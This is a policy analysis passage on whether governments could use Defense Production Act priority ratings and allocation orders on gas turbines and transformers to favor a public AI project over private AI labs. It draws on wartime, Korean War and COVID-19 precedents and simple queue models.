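Adding Germany and Japan would bring in the factories in Berlin and Takasago. At first, this would help the public project more than it hurt private labs, because a few voluntary favors could supply one campus. To restrict the factories' sales to private labs, the German and Japanese governments would need new legislation or a serious emergency. They might pass legislation quickly if they agreed on the aim. Germany rewrote its energy security law within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

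The partners could also use the American system instead of creating their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)* explains that the Department of Commerce can authorize foreign governments, case by case, to give orders priority ratings after an American department has found that the order promotes national defense. Germany and Japan could then buy turbines from Greenville with binding priority for their parts of the project. This would put more pressure on American production and would not require any order to Berlin.

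A project without the United States would have plenty of factories on its territory but little authority over their customers. If it included only Germany and Japan, its share of turbine output would fall to 32 to 37 percent. Its governments could reserve turbines by paying for them early, and the wait might be shorter than at GE Vernova. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) puts the wait at Siemens Energy at about three years, less than the size of its order book suggests.

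South Korea would be a more useful partner than Germany or Japan for controlling the supply of transformers, and Mexico might be too, but neither South Korea nor Mexico is in any of the three groups. Even a broad alliance would struggle to block every source of supply, because transformer makers operate in many countries and can move some work between factories.

### Where does China fit?

China is the largest producer and exporter of transformers, with customers in the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Europe. It sells far fewer heavy-duty gas turbines. Dongfang Electric, a state-owned manufacturer, developed the 50 MW G50 and won an export order from Kazakhstan in 2025. China's larger 300 MW design first ran in 2024 and does not yet have the operating record that most foreign buyers want.

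The Chinese state owns the country's main turbine makers, so it controls them more directly than the American government controls GE Vernova. It could give a national AI project priority without a public rating system. No Western project could count on those factories, though a private lab that couldn't get turbines elsewhere might turn to them if its government allowed the purchase.

American restrictions on foreign grid equipment have changed several times. In May 2020, President Trump gave officials the power to block grid equipment from foreign adversaries. The Department of Energy then banned some Chinese equipment at utilities that supplied critical military sites, and the Biden administration withdrew that ban in April 2021. Tariffs from Trump's first term added 25 percent to the cost of Chinese transformers. Security concerns would make it hard for a lab with government contracts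 to install one.

China can also put pressure on foreign factories. In April 2025, it began requiring licenses to export yttrium, a metal that turbine makers use in the ceramic coating on hot blades. Tighter licensing could reduce output in Greenville, Berlin and Takasago at the same time, leaving both public projects and private labs with fewer turbines.

### Are American data centers crowding out other countries?

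According to Jaffe, Bruch said in August 2026 that a lot of turbine capacity had been going to data centers and the United States, and that this had led buyers with other uses to postpone their decisions. He did not name the buyers or their countries. His remark is also weaker evidence than a complaint from an importing government, because manufacturers benefit when customers think they should order soon.

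Other countries are still getting turbines. GE Vernova's new contracts in the second quarter of 2026 included customers in Brazil and Qatar. Of the ten large turbines Mitsubishi booked that spring, six were for Japan and four for the United States. Utilities in poorer countries are probably the most likely to lose out, because they can't easily make a large payment years before a plant earns any money.

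An American priority order could make this worse, since GE Vernova might delay foreign utilities' orders to avoid delaying those of its biggest American customers. If the delays affected Germany, Japan or their close partners, the United States would find it harder to get voluntary help from the turbine factories in Berlin and Takasago.

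## How have governments used these powers on power equipment and in other shortages?

The United States rationed turbines, or the metals that went into them, during the Second World War and the Korean War. In 2020, it used priority ratings to put COVID-19 vaccines ahead of other medicines, and one drug company went without supplies for about four months. Since 2022, it has mostly responded to shortages of power equipment by offering money, which does not change anyone's place in the queue. It is not known to have used the Defense Production Act to hold back a private competitor of a government project.

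### The Second World War

By 1942, American factories could not build enough steam turbines. Ships needed them to turn their propellers, and utilities needed similar machines to generate electricity for new arms factories and aluminum plants. The War Production Board, the civilian agency that managed the war economy, had relied on priority ratings, which worked much like today's.

The ratings broke down because the military had ordered more than the country could make, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government. In January 1942, the Board totaled the year's production programs at about $60 billion, 50 percent more than the $40 billion it thought feasible. Many orders were urgent, and a manufacturer with more top-rated orders than it could fill had to take them in the order they arrived. The Navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for a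 ship that was a year from launch while the Army waited for equipment it needed at once.

Buyers made this worse by asking for too much, too early. Some shipyards had steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

Today's rules settle such conflicts first by required delivery date, but wartime buyers exaggerated those dates too. A single public AI project would not cause this problem, but a government that gave priority ratings to many other buyers' orders to delay private labs' orders would start to recreate it.

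#### From ratings to allotments

The Board first had to make the services ask for less. The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November. From October 1942, the Board also required about 10,000 large contractors to report all their needs, and it told each plant how much material it could buy. Industrialists and the Army complained that this system was unworkable.

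The Board's vice chairman, Ferdinand Eberstadt, replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan, which he presented in November 1942. Every quarter, the Board divided the country's steel, copper and aluminum among government agencies called claimants. Each claimant divided its share among its contractors, who passed part of it to their own suppliers. By August 1943 there were 14 claimants, including the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Office of War Utilities Director, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). Warships, merchant ships and power plants thus drew on the same limited supply of metal.

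The plan took full effect in July 1943, eight months after Eberstadt presented it. A government rationing turbines today would deal with far fewer factories, but would probably still need months to collect the orders and decide how to divide the supply.

Dividing up metal did not solve the shortage of finished parts. As *Full Tide of War* explains, there could be enough steel for every ship due in a quarter but too few valves or motors. Turbines were among the scarce parts. In February 1943, the Board issued General Scheduling Order M-293, which put such parts into three groups. A buyer needed the Board's approval before ordering parts in the most critical group. The Board could choose the factory, which had to accept the order if the buyer met its usual price and terms. The Board could also freeze the delivery schedule so that buyers with better ratings could not disrupt it.

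An order like M-293 would delay private labs far more reliably than a priority rating would, because a lab would need permission to join the queue.

However, the Board needed a lot of information to judge which orders were urgent. It asked contractors to trace each part to the ship, tank or factory it was for. It made this tracing compulsory in September 1943, then simplified it in February 1944 because the paperwork had become unmanageable. Officials today would have to do similar tracing to find out which utility turbines were for private data centers.

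Krug (1945), the Board's chairman, wrote in *War Production in 1944* that parts had been a problem for at least half of 1943 but seemed well under control in 1944. The new scheduling rules probably helped, but they were not the only cause, because several military programs were also leveling off by then and the country had built many new factories.

#### Who went first and who waited

Even the favored programs competed with one another. William Jeffers, who ran the government's synthetic rubber program, wanted authority to assign scarce materials to its new plants. Donald Nelson, then the Board's chairman, refused because those plants needed the same parts as ships and aircraft. The head of a public AI project might face a similar refusal if the military needed the same turbine blade castings.

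Utilities had some of the longest waits. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, stopped work on the Watauga and South Holston dams in 1942 because the Board wanted the materials elsewhere, and it did not resume work on Watauga until 1946. The government also installed two generators at Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State that had been built for Shasta Dam in California, because war plants in Washington needed the power sooner. Custom equipment can therefore be used at a different site if engineers adapt it, though few private customers would choose to do this.

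American electricity output rose by 73 percent between 1939 and 1944, and the country never had to ration power, according to *Electrical Power*, a short account on an alumni website. That suggests the Board could delay some utility projects without causing general shortages. However, many power plants had been running well below capacity after the Depression, an advantage that today's officials lack.

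The closest wartime parallel to a public AI project is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization in charge, wrote in its official history that the pace of its work depended largely on its priority for supplies. It started with a fairly modest rating, but in September 1942 its new commander, General Leslie Groves, persuaded Nelson to let him use the highest, AAA, when he needed it.

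The project then had to keep up with what its history calls the "gradual inflation of priorities". As other programs received better ratings, an order near the front of the line could slip back even though its own rating had not changed. The same could happen to a public AI project with a DO rating if the government began issuing DO ratings freely for energy equipment.

### The Korean War

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950. In 1951, officials revived the Controlled Materials Plan, which had rationed metal during the Second World War. The revived plan's list of products included steam turbine generator sets and gas turbines for use on land. A manufacturer could build only as many turbines as its metal allotment allowed, however many orders it had and whatever its customers were willing to pay.

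This time utilities had their own agency, the Defense Electric Power Administration in the Interior Department, to present their needs to the officials who divided the metal. Utilities were also in a stronger position than in 1942, because the military buildup needed aluminum and enriched uranium, which take enormous amounts of electricity to make. Between 1950 and 1953, American utilities increased their generating capacity by about a third. The controls ended in 1953, so any delays they caused lasted about two years at most.

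In 1952, a group of private utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply a new uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, which needed about as much power as two of today's largest AI campuses. The company built two coal-fired power plants with a combined capacity of more than 2 GW, and both were operating by 1956. The government got its electricity mainly by signing a long contract with companies that could build quickly. A public AI project could do the same, but the companies would now have to buy turbines that are sold out for years.

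### Gas for California and power lines for Puerto Rico

The best-known energy order under the Act since then involved fuel. By January 2001, California's electricity crisis had brought the utility Pacific Gas and Electric close to bankruptcy, and gas suppliers threatened to stop selling to it. On his last full day in office, President Clinton used the Defense Production Act and a natural gas law to make them keep selling. President Bush extended the orders, which ended in early February after less than three weeks. They mainly made the suppliers carry the risk that the utility would not pay, and did not take a factory slot from another customer.

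After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, federal agencies placed priority ratings on contracts to restore its power lines and local distribution equipment. The last customers still waited about eleven months for electricity. Difficult terrain, a bankrupt utility and disputes over contractors slowed the work, so the long wait is weak evidence about how well the ratings worked. It does show that priority ratings address only the delays caused by waiting for equipment.

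### COVID-19 and the loss of a production slot

The clearest recent example of displacement is Tepezza, then a new drug for thyroid eye disease, which makes the eyes bulge and can cause double vision or blindness. Its owner, Horizon Therapeutics, had expected sales of $30 million to $40 million in 2020 but sold $820 million, according to the company's *Form 10-K*.

Horizon had no factory of its own for the final stage of production and had booked slots with Catalent, a contract manufacturer, at a plant in Bloomington, Indiana. In late 2020, the US government ordered Catalent to put certain COVID-19 vaccine work first. Catalent then cancelled December slots for Tepezza that Horizon described as "previously guaranteed and contracted".

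Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed* reported in December that it was unclear which vaccine the order had put in Horizon's place. S&P Global (2021) later identified it as Moderna's.

#### How long the disruption lasted

Horizon announced the disruption on December 17, 2020 and started supplying the market again in April 2021, so patients faced a shortage of about four months. The company also delayed a safety study required by regulators and two planned clinical trials, one in patients with a long-standing form of the disease and the other in patients with scleroderma, which hardens the skin.

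Sales of the drug Tepezza were $344 million in the last quarter of 2020, S&P Global reported. At that pace, its maker would have lost or postponed roughly the same amount in sales during a full quarter without supplies, and more if demand was still growing.

While Catalent was doing the vaccine work, Horizon sped up an existing plan to make Tepezza in larger batches, so that each remaining slot would yield more vials. Regulators approved the change in March 2021, which let Horizon resume deliveries (Horizon Therapeutics, 2021). Horizon also added a second manufacturer, a project it had begun in early 2020, well before it lost its slots.

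Horizon Therapeutics recovered fully, selling $1.66 billion of Tepezza in 2021, according to its *2021 Annual Report*. That was twice as much as the year before and well above the $1.275 billion it had forecast in March. But Tepezza was the only approved drug for the disease, so patients could not easily switch to a competitor while they waited. A private AI lab that lost four months could lose customers and researchers to its rivals.

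#### What it means for a turbine customer

The case supports the earlier conclusion that a reservation gives a customer little protection. Horizon lost its slots even though it had a contract and an urgent medical use for them. The cancellations followed government orders for more vaccine work, and the government did not have to order anyone to delay Tepezza.

The vaccine case differs from turbines in two ways. A drug factory fills vials in short production runs, so a customer that loses one run may get another within months. A turbine factory with a full order book might not have another free slot for years, unless it delayed many customers slightly instead of moving one to the end of the queue. The vaccine also had far more public support than a government AI project would likely have. Even Horizon's chief executive praised the effort to speed up vaccine production while asking the government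 to consider other patients.

#### Displaced buyers abroad

American priority ratings also affected vaccine makers in other countries. In April 2021, Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to let American suppliers send his company more raw materials. Those suppliers had to fill rated orders for American vaccines first.

The Biden administration agreed to help India later that month, during a severe wave of infections there. In June, it removed the priority ratings from three vaccines that the United States was not using, so that suppliers could decide which customers to serve first. Diplomatic pressure and falling American need loosened the controls within a few months. Japan or Germany could put similar pressure on Washington if rated turbine orders delayed deliveries to their utilities.

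### Money for new supply

Press reports often describe both priority ratings and Title III funding as invoking the Defense Production Act, so readers can mistake a subsidy for government control of the order queue.

#### The 2022 determinations

In June 2022, President Biden signed five determinations that made clean-energy products eligible for Title III money. One covered transformers and other grid equipment, and the others covered solar panels, heat pumps, insulation and hydrogen equipment.

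Congress provided $500 million for the Defense Production Act in its 2022 climate law. Half of that went to heat pumps, through a program with published application deadlines, according to ENR's 2026 article *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. The president had also issued a determination for transformers under the Act, but no comparable program followed. Later in 2022, groups representing utilities and home builders asked Congress for $1 billion to expand transformer production under the Act, but Congress did not provide it.

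#### The determinations of April 2026

On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five more determinations, covering coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure". A White House official said the Energy Department needed the determinations before it could spend Title III money that Congress had approved in 2025 (Northey and Marshall, 2026, *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*).

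The determination most relevant to transformers is the one on the grid, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), which covers transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and the electrical steel used in transformer cores. It finds that American industry cannot supply enough of them in time without help, and it allows the Energy Secretary to make purchases, promise future purchases and finance new capacity.

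The White House's determination on large-scale infrastructure, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), is broader. It covers engineering, site preparation, permitting, financing, domestic manufacturing and "enabling infrastructure", but mentions neither data centers nor turbines. A gas plant would easily fit, even one serving a data center, and a turbine factory probably would too. Server halls would be much harder to describe as energy infrastructure.

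If the Energy Department used this authority to buy turbines, it would still need a priority rating to move ahead in the queue. The two powers could complement each other, since Title III money could pay the deposit to GE Vernova.

#### What the money has bought

Congress set aside $1 billion for the Act in its 2025 budget law, available until September 30, 2027. By late October 2026, the administration had announced the following energy projects, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

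| Project | Funding |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Appalachian Power transmission upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Delek oil refinery expansion in Tyler, Texas | Not yet announced |

The four known amounts total up to $592 million, and none of them pays for a factory that makes turbines or transformers. The transmission project should add about 290 MW of capacity for customers in two states, but the utility has to buy equipment for it, so such projects add to the demand for scarce equipment in the short term.

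The same $1 billion could have expanded supply. Judging by what Siemens Energy is spending in North Carolina and Hitachi Energy in Virginia, all of it would pay for about two factories for large power transformers, or help fund more if companies paid most of the cost.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* points to another possible source of money, the $375 million that Congress gave the Energy Department in its 2026 budget to strengthen the supply chain for transformers and other grid equipment. That money is separate from the Act, though the department could use some of it to prepare. The Defense Department has also requested $30.4 billion for the Act in 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress provided the year before. The request depends mostly on a separate budget bill, and the department might share only a small part of the money with energy projects.

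Title III would help a public AI project only if the project could wait. A transformer factory funded today would probably open in 2028 or later, and private labs would also benefit from the extra output.

### Proposals to use the Act for AI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the proposal closest to a public AI project with a priority rating. It recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. It also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give a DX rating to "items in the AI ecosystem" so that the program would have national priority.

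A DX rating would put the program's turbine blades ahead of most military work at the foundries. The armed forces would probably object if that delayed their aircraft, especially if the government gave the rating to everything from chips to transformers.

The commission recommended long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and did not propose to hold private labs back. Some of the labs would therefore have worked on the program and benefited from its ratings, while the companies left out would have lost their places in the queue for equipment. Under such a plan, the choice of contractors would matter more to a lab than the rules on ratings, and labs would have a strong reason to join.

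The government has used the Act on AI developers once, to collect information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. The order did not affect companies' access to equipment, and President Trump cancelled it in January 2025.

AI companies have generally asked for more supply. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to grid equipment, including transformers and the steel in their cores, and to provide grants and loans to help manufacturers shorten waiting times. Private labs would welcome such help because it would not require them to give up their place in the queue to another buyer.

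There appears to be no prominent proposal to use ratings or allocation orders against private data centers. A politician could present such a proposal as help for households. An energy industry official told Northey and Marshall that the administration was worried about electricity prices, which were rising as companies built AI data centers. Reserving turbines for utilities would be easier to defend this way than reserving them for a government AI project, although households would see little benefit until the utilities had built the plants.

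### The case against wide use of the Act

Critics on the left and right, including Grabow, object that the Act now reaches far beyond war. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, traces this to changes in the Act's definition of national defense. In 1950 the definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and repair of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009.

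Congress also increased funding for Title III, from $952 million in the ten fiscal years from 2010 to 2019 to at least $4.4 billion in the next six. Much of the increase went to responding to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, uses closer to the Act's original purpose than a coal terminal.

Defenders can reply that Congress made these changes deliberately and has renewed the Act at least 53 times. Congress also let the president's original powers to requisition property and control wages and prices expire in 1953. This record is good evidence against the charge that presidents have simply seized new powers, but weaker evidence against the charge that the powers are too broad, because Congress often renews the Act in a hurry as part of a larger bill.

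Favoritism is a more practical worry. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Northey and Marshall that Trump was abusing emergency powers to promote "politically favored fossil fuel projects". Roll Call found that the administration had announced several of the recent grants alongside Republican candidates in competitive races, weeks before the midterm elections. The administration had supported fossil fuels and the Constitution Pipeline long before the campaign, so this does not prove that politics decided the grants. But an official who can choose a pipeline for political reasons could also choose a turbine customer for political reasons, and early delivery of a few turbines may be worth more to an AI lab than a $42 million grant.

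Supporters respond that some shortages will not end without government help, because manufacturers fear another slump. The Federation of American Scientists argues that support under the Act can reduce that risk and speed up grid modernization. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, told clients that federal money could change the outcome for facilities that cannot otherwise raise capital affordably, but it doubted that paying for engineering and permits would be enough to get large projects built.

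This defense is much stronger for Title III than for ratings. A purchase guarantee can persuade a manufacturer to build a factory, while a rating only changes which customers wait for equipment. Congress also limits grants when it approves the money. Displaced customers bear the cost of a rating, which appears in no federal budget, so officials have less reason to use ratings sparingly.

The best argument for ratings is speed. In 2020, money alone could not have created another vaccine plant in time, and getting vaccines earlier justified delaying other medicines by a few months. A public AI project would have to show that waiting for equipment would do similar harm. That would be easier if it needed two turbines for an urgent defense system than if it wanted half a year's production to get ahead of private labs.

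## How far would priority ratings set back private data centers?

If a public AI project bought 5 GW of gas turbines with a priority rating, it would delay later orders at GE Vernova by about three months. If rated orders kept coming at 10 GW a year, the last customer in the queue would wait about two and a half years longer. A government would need enough rated orders to fill the factories, or an allocation order, to shut private labs out completely.

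### A simple model of the queue

Suppose a manufacturer has a queue of B gigawatts and produces C gigawatts a year. If new rated orders take R gigawatts of that output each year, C − R remains for everyone else, and the last unrated customer now in the queue waits B / (C − R) years. The results below are illustrative calculations, not manufacturers' forecasts.

In June 2026, GE Vernova had a queue of 116 GW and was about to reach an output of 20 GW a year, which gives a wait of 5.8 years. Rated orders of 5 GW a year would lengthen the wait for other buyers by a third, to 7.7 years, and 10 GW a year would double it to 11.6 years.

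The queue and factory capacity are both growing. In early December, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, forecast more than 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. The last row of the table assumes that output rises as planned, from 20 GW in 2027 to 30 GW in 2030, then stays there.

| Queue and output | No rated orders | 5 GW a year rated | 10 GW a year rated |
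|---|---|---|---|
| 116 GW, steady output of 20 GW a year | 5.8 years | 7.7 years | 11.6 years |
| 130 GW, steady output of 20 GW a year | 6.5 years | 8.7 years | 13.0 years |
| 130 GW, output rising to 30 GW a year | 5.0 years | 6.0 years | 7.5 years |

Planned growth in turbine production removes most of the extra delay. In 2030, GE Vernova could supply 10 GW of turbines to customers with priority ratings and still ship 20 GW to everyone else, which is as much as it now makes for all its customers.

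The model's five-year wait without priority ratings is close to reported waits. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that the average turbine took almost five years to arrive in 2025. The model also fits Mitsubishi's delivery dates. The company's 35 GW queue and estimated output of 8 GW a year imply a wait until late 2030, and Power Magazine reports that customers now in talks with Mitsubishi would typically get their turbines in 2030 or 2031.

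The formula fits Siemens Energy less well. The company's queue of 95 GW and shipments of about 15.5 GW a year imply a wait of six years, but its lead times are three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. The formula can overstate a new customer's wait because factories expand and some customers want later delivery.

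American ratings also bind only American factories, which probably make 12 to 16 GW of GE Vernova's 20 GW. A claim of 10 GW a year would take most of that American output at first, so the model can't sensibly handle a much larger claim until output grows.

### Which customers would lose the most time?

The formula gives the delay for the last customer in the queue. Customers nearer the front lose less time, because fewer rated orders go ahead of them before their turbines ship. The next table uses the 130 GW queue with rising output. It assumes that rated deliveries begin in January 2027 and that the factory moves all other customers back without changing their order.

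| Original delivery date | Delay with 5 GW a year rated | Delay with 10 GW a year rated |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3 months | 9 months |
| End of 2028 | 5 months | 14 months |
| End of 2029 | 7 months | 18 months |
| End of 2030 | 10 months | 24 months |
| End of 2031 | 12 months | 30 months |

A lab that ordered early would therefore increase its lead over one that ordered late. The delays for 2027 are also the hardest to impose, since the factory would have to divert turbines already under construction. In practice, GE Vernova could spare a favored lab by delaying another customer longer.

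A single purchase has a much smaller effect. If turbine output is 20 GW a year, a 5 GW purchase takes a quarter of a year's output, so it delays every later order by three months, and the delay doesn't grow after that. A 1 GW purchase delays them by less than three weeks. Customers whose turbines ship before the public project's are not delayed.

Private customers also make purchases this large. Reuters reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has a contract with GE Vernova for just under 8 GW at one site in Ohio, with deliveries due to pick up in 2028 and 2029. In December 2025, GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 GW under contract. Its queue has since grown by around 50 GW, ten times the public project's purchase. A rated order would differ from these private orders because it would enter near the front of the queue instead of at the back.

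A government might also get 5 GW through SoftBank's contract without moving hundreds of other machines. In November, SoftBank booked a $3.7 billion charge after revising its equipment plans for data centers, including the one in Ohio. If it no longer needs everything it ordered, the public project could offer to buy some of the equipment. GE Vernova has already collected more than half of the contract's value in cash, so SoftBank would presumably want a good price.

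### When would the delay reduce computing capacity?

If officials began diverting heavy-duty turbines in January 2027, private labs would not have less electricity than planned until mid-2028, because each turbine needs about 18 months of site work after it ships.

The effect would come sooner for aeroderivative turbines, which take about six months to commission, but they make up a small part of the order book by capacity. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova signed contracts for 61 of them and 52 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter. If each aeroderivative was the size of an LM2500, the 61 would total about 2 GW of the 20 GW signed that quarter.

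The lag between a turbine's delivery and its operation limits what a government could achieve this decade. Suppose it claimed 5 GW a year from January 2027 and GE Vernova spread the loss evenly among its customers. By the end of 2030, only the heavy-duty turbines delivered before mid-2029 would be producing power, and the government would have taken 12.5 GW of those through rated orders. Data centers would have lost 2.5 GW if they account for 20 percent of the queue, or 5 GW if they account for 40 percent, counting what utilities buy on their behalf.

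Wood Mackenzie expects American data centers to add 86 GW between 2026 and 2030. The loss would be 3 to 6 percent of that growth, and less if some displaced data centers were abroad. Doubling the claim to 10 GW a year would double the loss, to between 6 and 12 percent.

A late turbine delays a campus only once everything else is ready, so some labs would be set back by less than the full turbine delay. If the government makes a lab's turbine ten months late but its gas pipeline is already eight months late, the government has delayed the campus by only two months. A campus that was otherwise ready, with finished buildings and installed chips, would lose all ten.

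#### Equipment that is already running

A priority rating applies to orders that a manufacturer has not yet filled, so it cannot be used to remove the ten gas turbines from OpenAI's campus at Abilene or disconnect its substations. Labs that already have large sites could keep training models on them during the delay and replace old chips with more efficient ones. Ratings would therefore hurt a newcomer with no campus more than a lab with several, which might make the private market less competitive without stopping the leading lab.

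Ratings could still delay spare parts for running plants. Turbines need new blades during major overhauls, and Power Magazine reports that most of the parts from Siemens Energy's expanded casting operations in Tampa will go to turbines already in service. If a foundry had to fill rated orders for new machines first, a lab might have to wait for replacement blades. In the meantime, it could run its turbines for fewer hours or buy more power from the grid.

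### Who else would wait?

Most of the harm would fall on customers that have nothing to do with AI. If the public project took 5 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, other customers would receive 20 GW less over the four years. Based on GE Vernova's figures, traditional power companies would lose 16 GW of that and data centers 4 GW, although some of those power companies would have used their turbines to serve data centers.

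Utilities need turbines to replace old power plants and to keep up with demand from homes and factories. A utility whose turbines came a year late could run its old plants longer, buy power from its neighbors or turn new customers away. It would probably turn away the largest new customers first, and these are often data centers, so some of the delay would reach private labs. But it could also turn away a new factory.

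Hospitals seldom buy heavy-duty turbines, but some run small ones for heat and power, and all depend on the local utility. Existing safeguards do little for them. The Department of Energy requires its emergency-response office to look, as far as practicable, for conflicts between a new rating and other federal programs, which do not include privately run hospitals or city utilities.

The government could spare these customers and make data centers give up all the turbines the public project needs. The next table shows the effect on the last data center in GE Vernova's 130 GW queue, again assuming that the project claims 5 GW a year and that output rises.

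| Who gives up turbines | Wait for the last data center |
|---|---|
| All customers | 6 years |
| Data centers, including those that utilities buy for (40 percent of the queue) | 8.5 years |
| Data centers that buy directly (20 percent of the queue) | Until the 2050s |

In the last case, direct purchases for data centers would get nothing in 2027 or 2028, because the public project wants more than the 4 GW and 4.8 GW they would otherwise receive in those years. From 2030 they would get only about 1 GW a year. The same public claim that would delay labs by a year if all buyers shared the reduction would almost completely stop the labs' direct purchases.

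Exemptions reduce the policy's harm to the public but set private labs back much further. They also give labs a strong reason to buy through a utility, whose orders would be exempt.

### What would it take to shut private labs out?

A priority rating lets some buyers go first without barring the others. Unrated buyers would get nothing only if rated orders took a manufacturer's entire output, which at GE Vernova is 20 GW a year now and 30 GW a year by 2030. No AI project is likely to need that much. 10 GW a year is enough for about ten new campuses the size of Abilene annually, and a buyer may not use a rating to order more than it needs.

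The government could instead rate the orders of nearly everyone except data centers. About 104 GW of the 130 GW queue belongs to other customers. If all of them had ratings and wanted their turbines as soon as possible, data centers would get none until early 2031.

After that, the delay would depend on new orders. GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). If 80 percent of new contracts at that pace had ratings, the rated orders alone would exceed the company's output even in 2030, and data centers could wait indefinitely.

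That plan would work much less well in practice. A utility with no gas pipeline until 2031 cannot lawfully demand a turbine in 2028, so the 2028 slot might still go to a data center. Foreign utilities would need American officials to find that their orders promoted national defense. Issuing that many ratings would also weaken the public AI project's priority.

An allocation order would be more direct than priority ratings, if the government could make the necessary findings. Limiting data centers to 10 percent of GE Vernova's output, which is half their present share, would raise the wait for their last turbine from 5 years to 9.3. A limit of zero would exclude them entirely from the factories that the order could reach. In both cases, utilities and other customers would get their turbines sooner, so the order would have many supporters.

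Strazik expects at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, including about 90 GW of firm orders. That would nearly sell out GE Vernova's production through 2032, according to *GE VERNOVA - Bald schon bis 2032 ausgebucht?* (2026), a summary on the news aggregator HeadTopics. If so, a priority order that began in 2028 would have to delay even more customers.

### The end-use problem

A ban on turbines for data centers would be easy to evade, because electricity from any power plant can run a chip.

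A utility can buy a turbine and sell the power to a data center, as Entergy plans to do for Meta in Louisiana. The utility need not hide anything to do this, because many new plants serve homes, factories and data centers together, and nobody can say which turbine supplies which customer.

Giving rated turbines to a public AI project can also free up grid power for private labs. Suppose the project planned to draw 1 GW from the grid, but instead built its own plant with rated turbines. The utility could then sell that 1 GW to a nearby private data center, so a lab that lost its place in the turbine queue might still open its campus on time. This works only where power lines can carry the electricity to the new site, but a utility with spare capacity has a strong incentive to look for such a customer.

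A government that wanted to exclude private data centers would have to attach conditions to every turbine sold to a favored buyer. Each condition below closes a gap left by the one before it.

| Condition | How officials could check it | How a buyer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The turbine stays at the named site | Serial numbers, air permits and the maker's service records | Sell the electricity to a data center |
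| The plant does not supply private data centers | Power contracts and unredacted regulatory filings | Sell to a trader or a wholesale market |
| The utility connects no new private data centers for several years | Connection agreements and meters at large customers' substations | Divide a campus into smaller connections |

The first condition would be the easiest to enforce. GE Vernova has only about 100 gas-turbine customers, so officials could read each contract. Power Magazine reports that Siemens Energy's service agreements now last 17 years on average, so the company would probably notice if a turbine moved to another site.

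Tracking the electricity is much harder because, in a wholesale market such as Texas's, generators sell into a common pool and customers buy from it. A contract between a plant and a data center determines who pays whom, but it does not direct the plant's electricity to that building. Only the third condition, which covers the utility's whole network, would properly address this problem.

A softer rule would give a utility priority ratings for only part of its turbine order. If data centers accounted for 30 percent of its expected growth in demand, officials could rate 70 percent of the new turbines. But Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to account for 68 percent of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, so an average utility would get ratings for only about a third of the turbines it bought to meet growth. Homes and factories would share the resulting delays.

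Current reporting would not reveal these problems. The Department of Energy requires its nuclear weapons agency to report each year the number and value of its rated orders at each site. These totals help show how often officials use ratings, but they would not show who was buying a rated turbine's electricity five years later.

Officials would also need to enforce the conditions for years after delivery, because a utility could accept them, build the plant and then supply a data center once officials lost interest. If the government had to approve every large connection to the grid to prevent this, it would already be controlling who gets electricity, and the turbine order would add little.

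### The same estimate for transformers

A rated purchase of the six to nine large power transformers for a 1 GW campus would barely affect other buyers. Current figures for annual American deliveries are hard to find, but if buyers received an illustrative 1,000 a year, nine transformers would be about three days' supply.

A public program that built ten such campuses a year would need up to 90 units, or 9 percent of the supply. The average buyer waits 29 months, about 17 of them in the queue. If every supplier took a share of the program's orders, the time in the queue would rise to almost 19 months. The same 10 GW a year would delay the last customer in GE Vernova's turbine queue by two and a half years.

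But the burden would be less evenly spread, because American ratings do not bind foreign factories. If American plants make a fifth of the supply, or 200 transformers a year, the public program would take 45 percent of their output, and queueing time at those plants would rise from 17 months to 31. If the total supply is only 500 large transformers a year and American plants still make a fifth, the program would need nine-tenths of their output, and almost every other buyer would have to import.

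New factories would reduce the setback to private data centers. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030. A manufacturer that grew that much could sell a third of its larger output to rated buyers and still deliver as many transformers to everyone else as it does today.

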